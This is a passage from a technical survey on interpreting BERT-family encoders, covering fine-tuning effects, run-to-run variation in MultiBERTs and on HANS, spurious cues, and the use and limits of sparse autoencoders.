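| Encoder | Vector the probe received | After training on grammaticality | After training on sentiment |
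|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | CLS | +4.7 | −4.6 |
| BERT | Average of all tokens | +1.5 | −3.2 |
| RoBERTa | Opening token | +5.4 | −7.2 |
| RoBERTa | Average of all tokens | +1.7 | −4.9 |
| ALBERT | CLS | +3.4 | −5.2 |
| ALBERT | Average of all tokens | +0.7 | −2.7 |

Information about word order was apparently already available in the pretrained models' other tokens, and grammaticality training made it easier to read from the opening one. When the probe received the average of all the tokens, most of the gain disappeared, and the fine-tuned models were not significantly better than the pretrained ones. The losses after sentiment training remained with averaged vectors, so they could mean that the models forgot some of this information. But a linear probe can also lose accuracy because information has changed form.

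In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) found that fine-tuning moves examples with different labels further apart but largely preserves their original arrangement. Findings about pretrained BERT may therefore apply reasonably well to the lower layers of a fine-tuned copy. For the upper layers, and for tasks such as parsing, researchers need to repeat the analysis on the copy.

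### Twenty-five BERTs

Most studies of BERT use the weights that Google released in 2018. A property of those weights might come from BERT's design and training data, or from that run's random initial weights and order of training text. To separate the two, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained BERT-base 25 times for *The MultiBERTs*, varying both the initial weights and the text order. Each run took about 4.5 days on 16 TPU chips.

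The original BERT scored within the range of the 25 new ones on most benchmark tasks. It beat all of them at recognising duplicate questions but did worse on SQuAD. Slight differences in training settings may explain some of this.

The runs differed much more in a test of gender bias. Sellam and colleagues froze each encoder and trained a small network on its vectors to work out which person a pronoun refers to. They tested it on 720 template sentences about 60 occupations, and measured bias as the correlation between the system's gender preference for each occupation and the share of women or men in that job. Accuracy was about the same for every encoder (62.6% ± 1.2 points), but the correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. A researcher who tested only one encoder might have reported a negligible bias or a strong one. Some of the variation came from training the small network, but a large part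 came from pretraining.

Sellam and colleagues proposed a statistical method, the Multi-Bootstrap, for drawing conclusions from several runs. It repeatedly draws $n_s$ training runs and $n_x$ test examples at random, allowing repeats, and averages the score $\ell$ over both:

$$\hat\theta^{*} = \frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{j=1}^{n_s}\frac{1}{n_x}\sum_{i=1}^{n_x} \ell\big(X_i^{*},\, Y_i^{*},\, f_{S_j^{*}}\big)$$

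Here $f_{S_j^*}$ is the model from the $j$-th run drawn, and $X_i^*$ and $Y_i^*$ are the $i$-th example drawn and its label. The spread of $\hat\theta^{*}$ over many repetitions shows how much the result depends on the particular runs and examples.

They used this method to test whether training on text with randomly swapped male and female pronouns reduces the bias. Giving each of the 25 encoders some extra training on such text lowered the average correlation from 0.42 to 0.26 (*p* = 0.001). Training 25 new encoders on it from the start seemed to lower the correlation by a further 0.06. The *p*-value for this further drop was 0.005 when they resampled only the training runs, 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations, and 0.132 when they resampled both. Ignoring the limited number of occupations would have made a doubtful improvement look well established.

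Studies of a single model can still be useful. Someone who deploys the 2018 weights may want to know about those weights rather than the average result of the training procedure. But a claim about "BERT" in general needs evidence from more than one training run.

### One hundred copies of the same BERT

Fine-tuning adds its own randomness. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times from the same pretrained weights, varying only the initial weights of the new output layer and the order of the training examples.

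All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI test examples. Two copies gave the same answer on 93.1% of the examples on average, and there were 526 that every copy got wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose three shortcuts. The simplest is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This often works on MNLI, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". The table shows percentage accuracy on pairs where this shortcut gives the wrong answer. Guessing would score 50%.

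| Kind of pair | First sentence | Does not imply | Worst copy | Average | Best copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer | The lawyer visited the doctor | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| Prepositional phrase | The tourist by the manager saw the artists | The artists saw the manager | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised | The author saw the judge | 9 | 33 | 67 |
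| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge | The athlete saw the judge | 12 | 45 | 72 |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor | The student stopped the doctor | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Some copies applied the shortcut nearly every time, while others often avoided it. When the shortcut gave the right answer, every copy scored between 93% and 98%, so the copies that often avoided it were not just rejecting more pairs overall. All 100 copies failed on the passive examples.

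*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later study in which Juneja and colleagues examined the same copies. The copies that did relatively well on these pairs and those that failed lie in separate basins of the loss surface, which maps each setting of a network's weights to its loss. This suggests that fine-tuning produced two kinds of solution, not just better and worse versions of one. But the best copy averaged only 55% across the five kinds of pair, so even the successful group had a limited command of the syntax.

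Differences between runs can also come from the particular examples in the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports on 1,000 copies each of BERT-base and BERT-large, fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 points for BERT-base, but the estimate for an unlimited test set was 0.21. The choice of test examples therefore accounted for about 93% of the variance between BERT-base copies. For BERT-large, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the differences were real. Test-set noise cannot plausibly account for a range of 0 to 66% on HANS.

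### The case against the distinction

The copies tested on HANS were task-specific models. Each had one output, three possible labels and a clear measure of success, but that measure could not distinguish a copy that nearly always relied on word overlap from one that often did not. The results therefore give at least as much reason for caution about narrow models as about general-purpose ones.

Niven and Kao reported a similar problem in 2019 with a task in which a model has to choose the unstated assumption that makes an argument work. BERT reached 77%, only three points below untrained people. But its score depended on cues such as the word "not", which appeared more often in correct answers. When Niven and Kao built a version of the test in which these cues no longer helped, BERT did no better than chance. Researchers can therefore be wrong about how a model does a task even when the task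 is narrow enough to make clear what the model is supposed to do.

A fine-tuned model, such as the sentiment classifier, also keeps nearly all of BERT's network. Each task may use only a small part of it, which might be easier to understand. *When BERT Plays The Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, published in The Gradient, describes a search for such parts that removed the heads and feed-forward networks with the lowest importance scores. The parts that remained varied between fine-tuning runs and between similar tasks, and heads with interpretable attention patterns were not especially likely to remain. For most GLUE tasks, randomly chosen parts of the same size could also be retrained to score close to the full model.

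Some narrow models are easy to interpret. If a classifier gives each word a fixed weight and adds the weights up, researchers can see exactly how much each word contributed to the result. Much of that simplicity comes from the addition rather than the narrowness of the task, so comparing such a classifier with BERT mixes differences in architecture with differences in task. Comparing pretrained BERT with a fine-tuned copy isolates the difference that comes from having a task. Researchers can more easily ask a clear question about the fine-tuned copy, though its internal workings are about as complex.

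Thousands of systems may share one general-purpose encoder, so a single careful analysis could serve all of them, whereas an analysis of one sentiment classifier helps only its users. Developers can also make some changes once, such as the extra training on swapped pronouns, before anyone builds a system on the encoder. But the 100 copies all started from the same encoder, so no fact about that encoder alone could have predicted which ones would do well on HANS. Researchers can study the shared encoder to learn what information is available to the models built on it, but they need to test each model separately to learn what information it uses.

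### Looking for features without labels

Researchers can shorten the open list of questions by deriving the categories from the model's own vectors. Nikolaev and Padó did this with 6,507 English sentences. They took the feed-forward output at the main word of each sentence (usually its verb) in layers 3, 6 and 11 of BERT-base, along with the CLS vector. They used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the vectors varied most, and read the sentences at both ends of each direction.

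If BERT moves from grammar to meaning as the pipeline account suggests, the main directions in layer 11 should reflect meaning. Nikolaev and Padó mostly found shallower patterns:

- In layer 3, several directions picked out particular verbs, such as "have", or "said" together with quotation marks.
- In layer 6, the first direction mainly followed sentence length (a correlation of −0.62), while others separated out imperatives or verbs of creation such as "build".
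- In layer 11, the first direction again followed length (0.57), with recipes and other technical instructions at one end.
- For CLS, one direction had short conversational replies such as "Yeah, I bet" at one end.

Some directions had no obvious interpretation. Nikolaev and Padó concluded that high-level generalisations were conspicuously absent, and that BERT's vectors mostly reflect features useful for its two training tasks.

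The evidence is better for the second half of that conclusion. Principal components show only what varies most in the vectors, and in layer 3 the first three covered just 8% of the variation. Li and Subramani's probes could also recover inflection easily from BERT-base's top layer, even though no main direction in layer 11 corresponds to it. Because all the sentences came from one collection, the interpretability illusion could affect these labels too.

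### Dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders

Principal components have to be at right angles to each other, so BERT-base can have at most 768 of them. Dictionary learning drops this restriction. It describes each vector as a sum of a few directions from a much larger set, the dictionary, in the hope that each direction will correspond to one recognisable feature. Yun and colleagues applied it to BERT in 2021 and linked some of the directions to senses of ambiguous words, and others to sentence patterns or relations between distant words.

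Most recent work uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn the dictionary and also learn which entries to use for each vector. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies of them and give a common form of the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\lVert h - b - D z \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z)\Big], \qquad z = f_\theta(h)$$

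Here $h$ is the language model's vector, $f_\theta$ is the small network, and $z$ lists how strongly each feature is active. The columns of $D$ are the feature directions, and $b$ is a constant vector. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding $h$, and the second penalises using many features, often by summing the absolute values in $z$. The balance between the two terms is set by $\lambda$.

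Suppose $h$ is (3, 3), $b$ is zero and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The first two can rebuild $h$ with a strength of 3 each, a total of 6. The third can rebuild it alone with a strength of 4.24. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalties are 0.60 and 0.42, so training favours the single feature. Training also reduces its strength slightly, to about 4.19, because this lowers the penalty by more than it raises the error in rebuilding $h$.

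This objective doesn't measure whether (0.71, 0.71) means anything. A feature can help compress the vectors without matching a category people would recognise or a step in the model's computation, so researchers have to test for those matches separately.

### How reliable the features are

In artificial data, researchers know the true features and can count how many a sparse autoencoder finds. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment with 128 true features, in which one type of sparse autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them when it used 20 features per input but only 23.4% when it used 50. Nobody knows the right number of features per input for a real language model, and an autoencoder with the wrong number may still reconstruct the model's vectors well.

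A feature can also fail to activate when its property is present. This happens in absorption, where a specialised feature replaces a broader one in some cases. For example, a "plural noun" feature might be active for "boats" and "dogs" but not for "penguins", because a separate "penguins" feature already includes the plural. An inactive feature is therefore weak evidence that a property is absent, as is a failed probe.

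Another test compares real language models with copies that have random weights. In several settings, features from both received similar overall interpretability scores, so those scores cannot show that training produced the features. Probing research had a similar problem with untrained encoders.

Sparse autoencoders also do not always outperform simpler methods. On some classification tasks, their features seemed to work better than the model's ordinary vectors, but the advantage shrank when researchers used a stronger method to combine those vectors across tokens. When researchers tried to control which language Llama-3.1-8B writes in, a direction computed from average vectors scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for one based on sparse autoencoder features. The two methods used different layers, which may explain part of the gap. Results can also depend heavily on the prompt. An intervention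 on sentiment features in Gemma-2-2B raised F1 on SST-2 by 37.2 points with one prompt and by 3.0 with another.

Researchers can also change a feature and observe the effect on the output, as in the erasure experiments on BERT. If they replace $h$ with the autoencoder's imperfect copy, they cannot separate the effect of the change from the effect of the copying error. A better edit keeps the original vector and adds only the difference:

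$$h' = h + D(z' - z)$$

where $z'$ contains the new feature strengths. But even a clean edit can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which changing a direction altered the answer through a route that the model did not normally use. The edit worked, but it did not show how the model usually reached its answer.

They recommend an ordinary supervised probe when the researcher already knows which property to look for, and find sparse autoencoders more useful for discovering features nobody had listed. Researchers studying a general-purpose encoder often need the second kind of method, but most of this evidence doesn't come from such encoders. The recovery figures are from artificial data, and the Llama and Gemma results are from decoders. Only 15 of the 138 studies dealt with linguistic distinctions such as grammar, script or language identity.

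One of the few encoder results concerns multilingual-e5, which produces vectors for search in many languages. Removing features associated with a text's language from these vectors improved retrieval across languages, presumably because documents on the same topic then had more similar vectors. This shows that the features are useful for editing the vectors, but not that the encoder computes with them. Researchers could run a further test on BERT itself by training sparse autoencoders on all 25 MultiBERTs encoders and checking which features recur. A feature that appeared in only one encoder would be unlikely to be something that BERT's training recipe reliably produces.
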